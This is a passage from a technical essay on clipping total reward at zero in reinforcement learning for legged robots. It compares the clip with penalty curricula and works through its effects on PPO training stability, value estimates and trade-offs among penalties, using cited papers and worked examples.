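Engineers can still discourage damaging motion by having it end the rewards. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) does this for limits on torque, contact force and other quantities. A violation ends all future reward with a probability that, for most limits, grows with the size of the violation. The method assumes non-negative rewards, because losing future reward is a punishment only if that reward is positive. On flat ground in simulation, the resulting policy exceeded a torque limit 0.5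 percent of the time, against 8 percent for a competing method. But if a robot's foot is wedged and it has no prospect of a positive reward, this method would not discourage the damaging motion, because the robot has no future reward to lose.

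## How penalties take effect as training proceeds

Early in training, a legged robot stumbles and its penalties often exceed its task reward, in which case the clip sets the total reward to zero. Once the robot walks well, its net reward is nearly always positive, so the penalties count in full. The clip therefore resembles a curriculum, a schedule that makes a task harder as the policy improves. On this view, the robot first learns to follow commands and then to follow them gently, without anyone having to write a schedule. However, when the clip cancels excess penalties early in training, it also removes the reward for better tracking, which a curriculum would keep.

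### Standing still or lurching forward

Suppose the command is to walk straight ahead at 1 m/s, and an untrained policy can either stand still or lurch forward. When it lurches, it moves forward at 0.5 m/s, bobs at 0.5 m/s, tips at 2 rad/s, turns by mistake at 0.3 rad/s and uses 20 newton-metres at each joint. Standing takes 10 newton-metres per joint. Under the 2021 weights, counting only tracking, bobbing, tipping and torque, the rewards are:

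| | Standing still | Lurching forward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task reward, T | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Penalty, P | 0.02 | 1.30 |
| Net reward, T − P | 0.49 | −0.58 |
| Clipped reward | 0.49 | 0 |

Without the clip, lurching scores 1.07 less than standing. The clip raises lurching's total reward from −0.58 to zero, which narrows the gap to 0.49. Making the penalty on vertical velocity ten times larger would widen the gap to about 10 without the clip but leave it at 0.49 with it. Once the total is below zero, further penalties therefore don't push the policy any harder towards standing still.

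The incentive to fall is strongest at the start of training, when difficult movements are likely to get negative rewards. *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations* (2022) notes this for an imitation reward with an average of zero.

Even with the clip, standing still scores higher than lurching forward. If the program ignored penalties at first, lurching would score 0.72 and standing still 0.52, which would create an incentive to start moving. The clip can't reverse the order because it raises negative totals only to zero, and standing still already scores above zero.

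### Better tracking can earn nothing

If the lurching robot speeds up from 0.5 to 0.75 m/s and nothing else changes, its reward for linear velocity more than doubles, from 0.37 to 0.78. Its net reward rises from −0.58 to −0.17, but its clipped reward is still zero.

Gentler motion would produce a positive reward sooner. If the robot instead kept its speed and reduced its bobbing from 0.5 to 0.3 m/s, its penalty would fall by 0.64 and its net reward would rise to 0.06. In this example, the robot is first rewarded for reducing a penalty, which is the opposite of learning the task first.

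PPO takes later rewards into account, so it can still reinforce faster motion that helps the robot reach a positive total a moment later. But moving faster does not directly increase the reward until the total is positive.

*FMP* (2026) trains humanoid robots to move naturally. One version of its reward multiplies the task reward by a score for natural motion, so the robot is rewarded for progress only when it moves naturally. An untrained robot would receive almost no reward for progress, so the method uses a floor that limits how much a poor motion score can reduce the task reward. Clipping the total reward at zero doesn't set such a limit, and a large enough penalty can cancel the whole task reward.

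Robots often learn to walk before they learn to walk smoothly, but this can happen without a clip. In a webinar on training robots for real use, Kyle Morgenstein of the University of Texas at Austin attributes this order to the relative sizes of the reward terms. Early on, most of the critic's prediction error comes from the large task rewards, so the policy learns from those first. The small penalties affect the motion later, when the total reward appears to have levelled off, so Morgenstein advises training for two to five times longer than seems necessary. A policy that becomes smoother late in training is therefore weak evidence that the clip acted as a curriculum.

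The design of the task can also produce this order. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, the task reward depends only on being near a target at the end of the episode, so the policy first learns to reach the target and then improves its motion. To get started, the policy still needed an extra reward for moving towards the target, which the program removed once the task reward reached half its maximum.

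### A noisy policy softens the clip

During training, the program draws each action at random from a distribution around the network's preferred action, so that the robot tries different movements. The same policy therefore produces a range of totals, rather than the single total assumed for each behaviour so far. Some of these totals can be positive even if the average is negative, and the policy can learn from them.

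Suppose that the net reward X at a step has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then X = μ + σZ, where Z is a standard normal variable. Let φ be the density of Z, the height of the bell curve, and let Φ(z) be the probability that Z is below z. The net reward is positive when Z is above −μ/σ, which has probability Φ(μ/σ). All other cases contribute zero, so the expected clipped reward is

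E[max(0, X)] = ∫ (μ + σz) φ(z) dz, for z from −μ/σ to ∞
= μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ).

The last step uses the fact that the integral of zφ(z) from a to infinity is φ(a). To find how much a small increase in the average net reward is worth, differentiate with respect to μ while holding σ fixed:

slope = Φ(μ/σ) + (μ/σ)φ(μ/σ) − (μ/σ)φ(μ/σ) = Φ(μ/σ).

The slope is the probability that a step's total reward is positive, because adding a small amount to every total raises the clipped reward by that amount on the positive steps and leaves the others at zero.

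| Mean net reward, μ | Slope | Expected clipped reward | Samples needed, relative to no clip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2σ | 0.02 | 0.01σ | 11 |
| −σ | 0.16 | 0.08σ | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40σ | 1.4 |
| σ | 0.84 | 1.08σ | 1.1 |
| 2σ | 0.98 | 2.01σ | 1.0 |

For a noisy policy, the effect of the clip weakens gradually as the average net reward rises. When the average is two standard deviations below zero, raising it by 0.1 adds only about 0.002 to the expected clipped reward. When it is two standard deviations above zero, the same improvement adds 0.098, and the objective is almost the same as the unclipped sum.

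The slope applies to both task rewards and penalties because the mean μ is the average task reward minus the average penalty. Raising the average task reward by 0.1 therefore has the same effect as lowering the average penalty by 0.1. At μ = −σ, either change adds about 0.016 to the average clipped reward. The clip weakens both incentives equally, whereas a penalty curriculum weakens only the penalties.

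Many PPO programs rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard spread, which largely cancels a factor that applies to every step. But rescaling can't restore the information that the clip removed. Detecting a small improvement as reliably as without the clip takes 11 times as many independent samples at μ = −2σ and about 110 times as many at μ = −3σ (last column of the table).

The formula assumes that an improvement shifts every total by the same amount and leaves the spread σ unchanged. Real improvements often don't. Suppose half of a robot's steps are good, with a task reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.1, and the other half are bad, with a task reward of 0.2 and a penalty of 2. Two possible improvements then have these effects on the average reward:

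| Improvement | Gain without the clip | Gain with the clip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add 0.1 to the task reward at every step | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| Cut the penalty by a tenth at every step | 0.105 | 0.005 |

The clip keeps half the gain from better tracking but only about a twentieth of the gain from gentler motion, because most of the reduction in penalties occurs on steps whose total reward is below zero. This is the best argument for calling the clip a curriculum, since it favours the task over the penalties, but it requires a policy that already has some steps with positive total reward. A larger spread σ in the unclipped reward also raises the expected clipped reward even if the mean μ stays the same, so the clip can favour variable outcomes.

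### When almost no step is positive

If the penalties are so large at the start that almost every total is negative, the policy has almost nothing to learn from. Noise alone could cause this with the weights in *Shape Your Body*. Its penalty on the action rate is 3 times the squared change in the action from one step to the next, averaged over the joints. The noise in each action initially has a standard deviation of 1. If the program draws new noise at every step, the difference between two successive actions has a variance of 2, so the average penalty is 3 × 2 = 6, while perfect tracking earns only 3.

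If a robot has twelve joints and no other penalties apply, only about 8 percent of steps would have a positive total reward, even with perfect tracking. With a task reward of 1, which is more realistic for an untrained robot, only about one step in 1,700 would. *Shape Your Body* avoids this by starting training with the penalties off.

If the penalties were on from the start, the clip would make it harder for the policy to reduce the noise. Without the clip, lowering the standard deviation from 1 to 0.9 would cut the average penalty from 6 to 4.86, and PPO could learn from the difference. With the clip, the reward would be zero on nearly every step at either standard deviation. PPO programs also commonly add a small bonus for random actions to keep the policy exploring. With almost no reward to offset it, this bonus could increase the noise, and at a standard deviation of 2 the average penalty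 would be 24. Morgenstein considers the standard deviation the most important quantity to watch during training, ahead of the rewards, because a policy whose noise keeps growing doesn't settle on a behaviour.

An engineer can detect the problem by logging the fraction of steps on which the clip applies. The usual curves don't show this fraction, but one more line in the reward routine of LeggedGym-Ex, just before the clip, would record it:

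```
log[clipped fraction] = share of robots with total < 0
```

If improvements shift all totals equally, the slope in the table above is one minus this fraction. If the fraction stays near 1 after many updates, the penalties are too large for the current policy. A fraction near 0 means the clip has almost no effect and PPO is optimizing the plain sum.

The average can be misleading, since a fraction of 0.5 could mean that every robot has a negative total half the time or that half the robots always do. It helps to log the fraction separately for each type of terrain and each range of commanded speeds. The fraction can also rise again when training moves to harder terrain, even if the policy hasn't become worse. Other measurements are still needed, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends tracking task success, constraint violations and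 the individual reward terms as well as the total return.

If the fraction is too high, the engineer can reduce the penalties or make the task easier. Morgenstein describes a project that trained Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, to run at more than 5 m/s. A robot that can't yet walk gets almost no useful reward from a command to run that fast, so training began with commands of up to 1 m/s and the limit rose as the robot improved. Under a clipped reward, slower commands would also help by raising the task reward, which makes positive totals more common.

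### Raising the penalties on a schedule

A penalty curriculum reduces the penalties directly. It replaces the net reward with

T − kP,

where k starts at or near 0 and rises towards 1. The task reward counts in full throughout. The table compares how much the expected reward rises after a small improvement of size Δ that affects every step equally. In the last row, p is the chance that T − kP is positive.

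| Objective | Task reward rises by Δ | Penalty falls by Δ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sum | Δ | Δ |
| Clipped sum | Φ(μ/σ) × Δ | Φ(μ/σ) × Δ |
| Penalty curriculum | Δ | k × Δ |
| Penalty curriculum with a clip | p × Δ | p × k × Δ |

In the earlier example, lurching forward scores higher than standing still as long as k is below about 0.16. The clip alone doesn't create this incentive to move.

Hwangbo and colleagues used a schedule of this kind in 2019 because high penalties on motion had led to policies that stood still. They multiplied every cost by a factor k, except the costs for the task itself, such as the error in velocity. The factor started at 0.3, and after each update the program raised it to the power of 0.997:

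k(next) = k^0.997.

Because k is below 1, each update increases it slightly. It reaches 0.41 after 100 updates, 0.76 after 500 and 0.9 after about 810, and continues to approach 1. Hwangbo and colleagues suggest choosing the starting value by watching whether the robot tends to stand still during the first hundred updates. They also suspect that many other schedules that rise steadily towards 1 would work about as well.

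Aractingi and colleagues had the same problem with Solo12, a small four-legged robot. It learned to ignore the velocity command and stand still, which kept several penalties low. They increased k linearly from 0 to 1 and compared the results with other set-ups, with three training runs for each. Their full method, which also delayed rough terrain until late in training, gave a final average reward that was higher and varied less between runs. Without a curriculum, the policies kept the penalties low but tracked the command poorly. Policies trained on tracking alone followed the command very well but incurred large penalties.

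These results support teaching the task first, but each set-up was run only three times. The full method's higher reward early in training may partly reflect the smaller penalties at that stage. The final rewards are a fairer comparison, since k has reached 1 by then. Aractingi and colleagues describe their reward as a plain sum, so the experiment doesn't show whether a curriculum works better than a clip.

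Later projects have kept the idea but changed the schedule. *One Policy to Run Them All* (2024), which trains a single policy for many different robots, raises all penalties linearly from zero, over 20 million steps for ANYmal and 15 million for Barkour v0, another quadruped. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) also raises its penalties from zero, and reports that this makes training less sensitive to their exact weights. This is useful because the project trains a separate policy for each of about a thousand computer-generated robots, using almost the same weights for all of them. NVIDIA's *Training Tips* similarly recommends starting with minimal penalties and adding those on torque, joint limits and abrupt actions once the policy can learn the task.

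A schedule based only on time can increase the penalties faster than the policy improves. The lurching robot has a task reward of 0.72 and a penalty of 1.30, so its total becomes negative when k exceeds 0.72/1.30, or about 0.55. If it is still lurching at that point, the robot again has an incentive to fall, unless the program also clips the total.

Some programs avoid this by tying k to performance. Bohlinger and Peters (2025), in *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization*, start with a coefficient of 0, raise it after each successful episode and lower it after each unsuccessful one. Success can mean, for example, a small enough tracking error or a long enough episode. Several successes or failures in a row change the coefficient faster. The coefficient controls the penalties, terrain, random pushes and variation in the robots' bodies. In their experiment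 with 50 robots, the best policy reached an average coefficient of 0.88, so some robots were still training with reduced penalties.

*GeCCo* (2025), which trains a policy to touch the ground or objects at specified points, also starts its penalty scale at zero and raises it with the curriculum level. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, 2025) continuously adjusts the balance between reward and penalty according to the penalties the robot receives during training.

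Reducing the penalties doesn't always stop a robot from standing still, because it can earn the reward for not turning without taking a step. *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025) addresses a similar problem by keeping the weight on angular velocity at 0.2 for the first 200,000 training steps and then raising it to 0.4, so that the robot learns to walk before it learns to walk straight.

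A curriculum also has drawbacks that the clip avoids. Someone has to choose the schedule, and the objective changes during training, so the critic has to keep adjusting its predictions. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns that abrupt changes can make this harder, and that the policy may end up suited to an intermediate version of the objective. For example, a policy trained for long without penalties might learn to shake its joints and then have to unlearn this. The clip needs no schedule, and the reward function stays the same throughout training.

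### A clip and a schedule together

*Shape Your Body* combines the two methods. It uses a curriculum coefficient c, which follows the performance-based scheme of Bohlinger and Peters. Leaving out the time step, its reward is

r = max(0, T + c(0.05 − P)) + 0.05c.

Here T contains only the tracking terms and is at most 3. P is the sum of 19 penalties at full strength. The two values of 0.05 are alive bonuses, one inside the clip and one outside it.

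At the start of training, c is 0, so the penalties and both alive bonuses are off. The reward is T, which is never negative, so the clip has no effect and the robot has no incentive to fall.

The clip can take effect only later, when

c > T/(P − 0.05),

provided that P is above 0.05. The lurching robot would have a task reward of about 1.43 under these weights. If its penalty at full strength were 3, the clip would apply once c exceeded 1.43/2.95, or about 0.48. But c rises only after successful episodes, so a policy that still lurched might never get that far. In this design, the schedule introduces the penalties, and the clip limits the damage when they become too large for the robot's current abilities. That could easily happen, because the same coefficient also increases the variation in the robots' bodies. A policy that walks well with the standard body may stumble with a much larger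 or smaller one.

The bonus outside the clip rewards survival even when the clipped part is zero. At c = 1, it adds 0.001 per step after scaling by the 0.02-second time step. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying in the zero region forever is then worth 0.1 instead of 0, which makes it better than falling. The bonus is small compared with the reward for perfect tracking, which is 0.06 per step.

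The same coefficient also changes what counts as a fall. At c = 0, an episode ends if the robot's body drops below 80 percent of its normal standing height. This threshold decreases steadily to zero at c = 1. Once the penalties reach full strength, a robot can hardly end its episode by falling, so it has little to gain from a fall even without the clip. The unclipped bonus also loses much of its purpose, since a robot lying on the ground can collect it too. The incentive to fall is therefore most likely to matter at intermediate values of c, when the penalties are already substantial and a fall can still end the episode.

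## What clipping does to value estimates and learning stability

Clipping the total reward at zero also limits how much a single bad step can disturb training. The critic learns by reducing squared errors, so without the clip, one very large penalty can outweigh thousands of ordinary steps. With the clip, no step scores below zero unless a termination penalty is added afterwards. But when nearly every step scores zero, the usual training code magnifies whatever noise is left.

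### One glitch in a batch

Some penalties have no practical upper limit. Simulated motors usually have a torque limit, but joint acceleration can spike when a foot hits the ground, or when the physics engine lets two bodies overlap and then forces them apart. *Genesis backflip*, a public project that trains the Go2 to walk and do backflips, calculates acceleration as the change in joint velocity over one time step. Its walking reward squares this number and multiplies it by 0.00000025.

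After scaling by the time step, the penalty is then 0.00125 for a footfall that changes one joint's velocity by 10 rad/s within a fiftieth of a second. For a glitch that changes it by 1,000 rad/s, the penalty is 10,000 times as large, or 12.5, which is more than the reward for 400 steps of perfect tracking. The simulator settings may allow such a glitch, since the default limit on angular velocity in LeggedGym-Ex is 1,000.

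Suppose one such glitch occurs in a batch of 98,304 steps, or 24 steps from each of 4,096 robots. Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Phase*, still use this batch size for legged robots. The critic's target for each step is its old prediction plus the estimated advantage, so the glitch also lowers the targets for the steps before it. With the usual γ of 0.99 and λ of 0.95, the effect shrinks by a factor of 0.9405 for each step further back. If the glitch occurs on the last of a robot's 24 steps, it adds about

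12.5² × (1 + 0.9405² + 0.9405⁴ + … + 0.9405⁴⁶) ≈ 1,280

to the critic's total squared error. If the critic is typically wrong by 0.1 elsewhere, all the other steps together add about 980. One robot's glitch therefore counts for more than everything else in the batch. With the clip, the robot would get zero on that step instead of its usual 0.02 or so, and the sum above would be about 0.003.

The glitch also distorts the advantages. PPO makes the robot's last several actions less likely, even if the physics engine caused the spike. Other robots' actions are affected too, because the code normalises the advantages across the whole batch:

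normalised advantage = (advantage − batch mean)/(batch standard deviation + 0.00000001).

*Genesis backflip* has this line in what the project describes as a modified copy of RSL-RL 1.0.2. Rudin and colleagues used the same version, according to Schwarke and colleagues. In the example, the glitch raises the standard deviation from 0.1 to about 0.15, so every other robot's advantages shrink by about a third.

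PPO's safeguards only partly help. The code limits the length of the combined gradient, which sets the direction and size of the next adjustment to both networks. When the critic's part is huge, this limit shrinks the policy's part along with it. The critic's loss is also clipped, so it stops moving a prediction towards its target once the prediction has changed by 0.2. But the initial gradient is still proportional to the full error, and 0.2 is a large change when the value of walking perfectly forever is only 3.

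### A lower bound on the return

The figure of 3 comes from adding up the largest possible tracking reward, 0.03 per step, with a discount factor of 0.99. With the clip, and leaving out the reward for long steps and any termination penalty, every return satisfies

0 ≤ return ≤ 0.03/(1 − 0.99) = 3.

Without the clip, the upper limit is the same but there is no lower limit. A floor at −0.1 per step would also limit the glitch's effect, by keeping returns at or above −10. Zero is the level that removes the incentive to fall, but it has no special importance for the critic's stability.

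A smaller critic error does not by itself mean better learning. If every reward were zero, the critic could predict the return perfectly and the policy would learn nothing. The error also depends on the scale of the returns, so it can rise while a policy improves.

### Capping a velocity penalty

The most relevant measurements come from a different kind of task. Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, trained simulated machines to reach a target position and stay there. They used PPO on seven tasks: two-link pendulums called Acrobot and Pendubot, a single and a double pendulum on a cart, a quadcopter, a Franka robot arm and a humanoid. Each reward had the form

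r = r₀ − βe,

where r₀ depends on position, e is a squared-velocity error and β is the weight of the velocity penalty. For Pendubot,

r₀ = 1 − 3[(1 − cos θ₁) + (1 − cos θ₂)],

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles of the two links from upright, and e is the sum of the squared joint velocities.

Each setting had five training runs with different random seeds. The main measure was stable dwell, the longest unbroken time that a machine stayed close to the target and nearly still, averaged over its trials. For Pendubot, both links had to be within 0.15 rad of upright and both joint speeds below 0.5 rad/s.

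Without any velocity penalty, success rates on all seven tasks were between 87 and 100 percent. The policy still learned to brake because overshooting the target lowers later position rewards, and the critic's value estimates include those rewards. Large penalties were harmful. At the largest penalty weight tested, Acrobot and the double pendulum never succeeded, and the humanoid's dwell time fell from 6.74 to 0.089 seconds.

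Zhang and colleagues then capped the velocity error for Pendubot and Franka at 4:

r = r₀ − β × min(e, 4).

In the five-seed comparison, the cap restored much of the performance lost at large β. The table shows more detailed measurements from seed 42 alone. The dwell column shows the best result in each run, and the other columns show averages over five late checkpoints.

| Task and velocity penalty | Stable dwell | Average return target | Size of the lowest return target | Critic's mean squared error |
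| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendubot, β = 0 | 6.87 s | 31.9 | 910 | 320 |
| Pendubot, β = 1, no cap | 0.018 s | −928 | 3,010,000 | 26,500,000 |
| Pendubot, β = 1, capped | 5.72 s | −245 | 1,150 | 1,040 |
| Franka, β = 0 | 14.58 s | 94.5 | 69.1 | 0.495 |
| Franka, β = 1, no cap | 0.008 s | −819 | 1,910 | 1,090 |
| Franka, β = 1, capped | 9.46 s | −99.2 | 187 | 149 |

For Pendubot, the cap made the critic's error about 25,000 times smaller and turned a failed policy into a working one. The lowest return target is also consistent with the reward's lower bound. With the cap, the reward can't fall below −15 per step (−11 for hanging straight down and −4 for speed), so the return can't fall below −1,500. Without the cap, some targets were around −3 million.

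The Franka results are harder to explain by outliers alone. The critic's error fell only about sevenfold, yet dwell rose from almost nothing to 9.46 seconds. The cap also changes what the policy should do, because moving faster adds no further penalty once the squared-velocity error reaches 4. An uncapped penalty can be large enough to discourage a quick approach to the target, even with a perfect critic. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the benefit of more accurate value estimates.

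In both tasks, the best result came with no velocity penalty. Zhang and colleagues found an exception when they specified only the position and orientation of the Franka's hand. The arm has a spare joint, so it could keep moving while the hand stayed in place, and it met the speed limit only 9 percent of the time. A small velocity penalty (β = 0.001) raised this to about 78 percent. Walking rewards are closer to this exception, since a robot can track the commanded velocity with many different motions.

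### Why this is not the walking clip

Zhang and colleagues capped one penalty and left the total reward unclipped, so a Pendubot swinging too fast still gets a better reward for raising its links. Going from hanging straight down to having both links horizontal raises r₀ from −11 to −5, and the total reward rises by the same 6 points if the speed stays the same or stays above the limit.

Clipping Pendubot's total at zero would remove this reward for progress. Even with both links at rest and at the same angle, the total would stay at zero until they were within about 34 degrees of upright, so the policy would have to find that position largely by chance. The 2026 results therefore support limiting extreme penalties, but they don't show that a floor at zero helps train walking robots. The two methods have similar effects on a rare glitch during good walking. They differ most when a policy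 performs badly on nearly every step, because the zero clip then weakens the incentive to track better as well as to move more gently.

### When almost every reward is zero

Suppose that every reward in a batch is zero and no episode ends. The prediction error at each step is then

δ = 0 + γV(s′) − V(s),

so the advantages contain nothing except the critic's own inconsistencies. If these have a standard deviation of 0.001, normalising makes them 1,000 times larger, as large on average as the advantages in a batch full of useful rewards. The small constant in the formula prevents division by zero but is far too small to prevent this.

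Normalising discards scale, which is clearest with only two advantages. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that two unequal advantages become +1 and −1 whether they originally differed by 0.001 or by 10. Another common formula for the standard deviation gives about +0.71 and −0.71 instead. The paper studies a different method, which tries random changes to a language model, but the arithmetic applies to any batch. It also warns that when most rewards are zero, a few samples determine the standard deviation, which makes the scaling noisy.

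Normalising magnifies a rare useful reward by the same factor as the noise around it, so the reward is no harder to distinguish. But the policy can change substantially even when the batch contains almost no information. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which introduces a general-purpose learning algorithm called DreamerV3, notes that the magnified noise can outweigh the bonus for random actions and stall exploration. DreamerV3 therefore scales large returns down but never scales small ones up.

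A similar rule for PPO would divide the advantages by their standard deviation or by a fixed minimum, whichever is larger. With a minimum of 0.01, the noise in the example would grow to 0.1 instead of 1. The right minimum depends on the scale of the rewards, so an engineer who changed all the reward weights would have to change the minimum too.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, can add to the problem. The code in *Genesis backflip* measures how much the policy has changed and multiplies the learning rate by 1.5 if the change is less than half the intended amount. If random errors cancel out and the policy barely changes, the code makes larger adjustments, up to a fixed limit.

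Large batches reduce the risk because independent errors mostly cancel over 98,304 steps. The critic's errors are correlated, though, because one network makes all the predictions and can be wrong in the same way about thousands of similar states. The rewards in a batch from walking robots are rarely all zero, because standing upright often earns a positive reward. The risk is greatest when penalties are very large from the start. In the earlier example based on *Shape Your Body*, only about one step in 1,700 would have a positive total, or roughly 58 steps in a batch of 98,304. A termination penalty applied after the clip would add some information.

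### The precedent in Atari games

Researchers training programs to play Atari games had already accepted a less accurate objective in return for more stable learning. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih and colleagues replaced rewards above 1 with 1 and rewards below −1 with −1. Scores differ enormously between games, and clipping let the researchers use the same learning rate for every game. But it also removed differences between rewards within a game. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200, yet both count as 1 after clipping.

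Van Hasselt and colleagues, in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), removed the clip and rescaled the critic's targets as training went on. Overall performance did not suffer, and the programs sometimes played in qualitatively different ways. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) argues that clipping rewards changes the original problem and can make the best behaviour unattainable.

The Atari clip keeps the sign of every reward, so a loss and no change still produce different rewards. Clipping a walking robot's total reward at zero turns every negative total into zero, which removes that difference. It also gives mildly and severely rough motion the same reward when both totals are negative.

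### No direct comparison so far

A brief search of papers and the web found no experiment that trained the same walking robot with and without the clip at zero. The claim that this clip stabilises learning is therefore based on arithmetic showing the effect of outliers, related experiments such as those of Zhang and colleagues, and the clip's widespread use.

Comparing training with and without the clip would be easy, because LeggedGym-Ex has a flag for it. Five runs of each would take less than four hours on one graphics card, assuming the twenty minutes per run that Rudin and colleagues needed. Tracking error, falls, torque and joint acceleration would be fairer measures of success than total reward, because the clip raises the total for the same behaviour.

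A third set of runs with a floor well below zero would help explain any difference. That floor would limit the penalties from glitches but keep ordinary negative rewards and the incentive to fall. If these runs did as well as those clipped at zero, the benefit would probably come from removing outliers. Outliers would be an unlikely explanation if the runs did as badly as the unclipped ones.

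## Which trade-offs among penalties are lost

Clipping the total at zero leaves every weight unchanged but limits what the penalties can cost together. At a single time step,

max(0, T − P) = T − min(P, T),

so the robot loses either the full penalty P or the task reward T, whichever is smaller. While P is below T, the terms trade against each other at the rates that the weights set, exactly as in a plain weighted sum. Once P reaches T, more penalty costs nothing, and some preferences that the weights would otherwise express disappear from the objective.

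### How two policies change places

As shown earlier, the clipped reward equals the net reward plus the shortfall:

max(0, X) = X + max(0, −X).

Discounting both sides and adding them up over an episode gives the same relation for a whole policy π:

C(π) = L(π) + S(π).

Here L is the expected return under the plain sum, C is the expected return with the clip, and S is the expected discounted total of the shortfalls. If policy A has a higher return than policy B under the plain sum, the clip reverses their order exactly when

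S(B) − S(A) > L(A) − L(B).

For clipping to rank B above A, B's total shortfall below zero, S, must exceed A's by more than B trails A under the plain sum. Very bad steps help B in this comparison because the clip removes the part of their penalties that takes the total reward below zero. If neither policy ever has a negative total, S is zero for both and the order stays the same.

The losses below follow mathematically from this relation, not from observations of trained robots. Examples involving a robot use the 2021 weights. The numbers leave out the air-time term, the termination penalty and, unless noted, discounting.

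### Severity

Since a vertical speed of 0.61 m/s already cancels a perfect tracking reward of 1.5, any higher speed costs the same.

| Vertical speed | Penalty | Reward lost with the clip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 m/s | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 m/s | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 1 m/s | 4 | 1.5 |
| 2 m/s | 16 | 1.5 |

A body in free fall reaches 0.61 m/s in less than 2 cm. Rudin and colleagues trained their robots on stairs up to 20 cm high. A free fall from that height ends at 1.98 m/s, with a penalty of 15.7. With the clip, the last step of the 20 cm fall lowers the reward no more than the last step of the 2 cm fall does.

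Losing information about severity can be worthwhile. The velocity cap that Zhang and colleagues tested also gave fast and very fast swings the same penalty, but it let training succeed at large penalty weights, where it otherwise failed, and did no harm at small ones. Later position rewards already discouraged overshooting, so the penalty was needed only for the arm's spare joint, whose motion didn't affect any other reward.

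The same distinction suggests which walking penalties the clip can safely limit. A violent stumble usually throws the robot off its commanded velocity, which reduces later tracking rewards and so discourages stumbling even if the clip limits the penalty. A hard footfall that leaves the robot at its commanded velocity doesn't reduce later rewards in simulation, so only the penalty discourages it.

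### Relative weight

Because LeggedGym-Ex clips only the total, all the penalties share one limit. At a vertical speed of 0.7 m/s, the penalty for bobbing is 1.96, which alone brings the total to zero. The robot could then raise its torque from 10 to 80 newton-metres at each of twelve joints. This would subtract another 1.51 from the plain sum, about as much as perfect tracking adds, but the clipped total would stay at zero.

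Clipping can favor rough motions that happen on the same step, even though none of the reward weights encodes that preference. Suppose a robot earns a task reward of 1.5 on each of two steps, and receives a penalty of 1.5 for a hard landing and 1 for a burst of torque. If the landing and the burst fall on different steps, the rewards are 0 and 0.5, so the total is 0.5 with or without clipping. If both fall on the same step, the rewards are −1 and 1.5. The total is still 0.5 without clipping, but clipping raises the −1 to 0 and the total to 1.5.

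Capping a single penalty doesn't have this effect, because every other term keeps its price.

### Prohibition

An engineer sometimes wants to rule out a motion altogether, such as knocking a shin against the edge of a stair. With an unclipped sum, a large enough penalty weight can do this. If the motion brings 2 units of extra reward later and its penalty has a weight of w, the robot gains 2 − w, which is negative for any weight above 2.

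With the clip, a violation on a step with a task reward of 1 costs at most 1. The gain is

2 − min(w, 1),

which is at least 1 however large w is. The violation always pays.

A discount factor of 0.99 makes this limit very low. Perfect tracking forever is worth 100 times the reward for one step, so a one-step violation can reduce that value by at most 1 percent. If knocking a shin gets the robot up the stairs a little sooner and raises its discounted future reward by more than that, no weight on collisions will prevent it. A longer violation loses more, since the robot loses the task reward on each step. But because the clipped reward is never negative, no penalty weight can make the robot prefer stopping to continued damage.

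Clipping the total reward at zero doesn't weaken the deterrent against crashes, because a crash cuts off all future reward. It does weaken the deterrent against knee and shank contacts, which only subtract from the reward for that step.

Chane-Sane and colleagues apply the stronger deterrent to ordinary limits by multiplying all reward from a violation onward by 1 − δ. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 per step and its return is 100 if it stays within the limits. If violating them would add 2 units of reward, its return becomes (1 − δ) × 102, which is less than 100 for any δ above about 2 percent. For most limits, their method raises the maximum δ from 5 to 25 percent during training. The maximum is 100 percent for knee and body collisions and excessive foot forces.

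They also point out that a policy trained on a weighted sum compromises between the terms and isn't guaranteed to satisfy a constraint in every situation. The plain sum rules out a violation only if the penalty's weight exceeds the largest gain the violation could bring, which an engineer seldom knows in advance. Setting a large weight is therefore an imperfect way to prevent violations, but it is the only way the weights provide, and clipping removes it.

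### Timing

Squared penalties normally favour steady effort over bursts, because doubling the effort on one step quadruples its cost. The clip can reverse this. Consider two steps, each with a task reward of 1, and let an effort of e cost 0.8e². A robot that needs a total effort of 2 can spread it evenly or use it all at once:

| Effort on the two steps | Plain sum | Clipped total |
| --- | --- | --- |
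| 1 and 1 | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 |
| 2 and 0 | −2.2 + 1 = −1.2 | 0 + 1 = 1.0 |

Without clipping, steady effort scores 1.6 higher than the burst. Clipping removes the burst's shortfall of 2.2, which is more than 1.6, so the burst then scores higher.

The best plan over many steps depends on the average effort the task needs. If effort is capped at 2 per step, steady effort is best up to an average of about 0.34. Above that, mixing steps at 0.34 with steps at 2 earns the highest clipped reward. At an average effort of 1, the mixture earns 0.55 per step, compared with 0.2 for steady effort.

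For example, a robot's body can descend 20 cm at a constant speed, or it can drop freely and land. The table includes only the vertical-velocity penalty, summed over the whole descent, and assumes that the robot tracks its commanded velocity perfectly.

| Way down | Duration | Penalty, plain sum | Reward lost with the clip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sinking at 0.3 m/s | 0.67 s | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sinking at 0.5 m/s | 0.40 s | 0.40 | 0.40 |
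| Free fall | 0.20 s | 1.06 | 0.24 |

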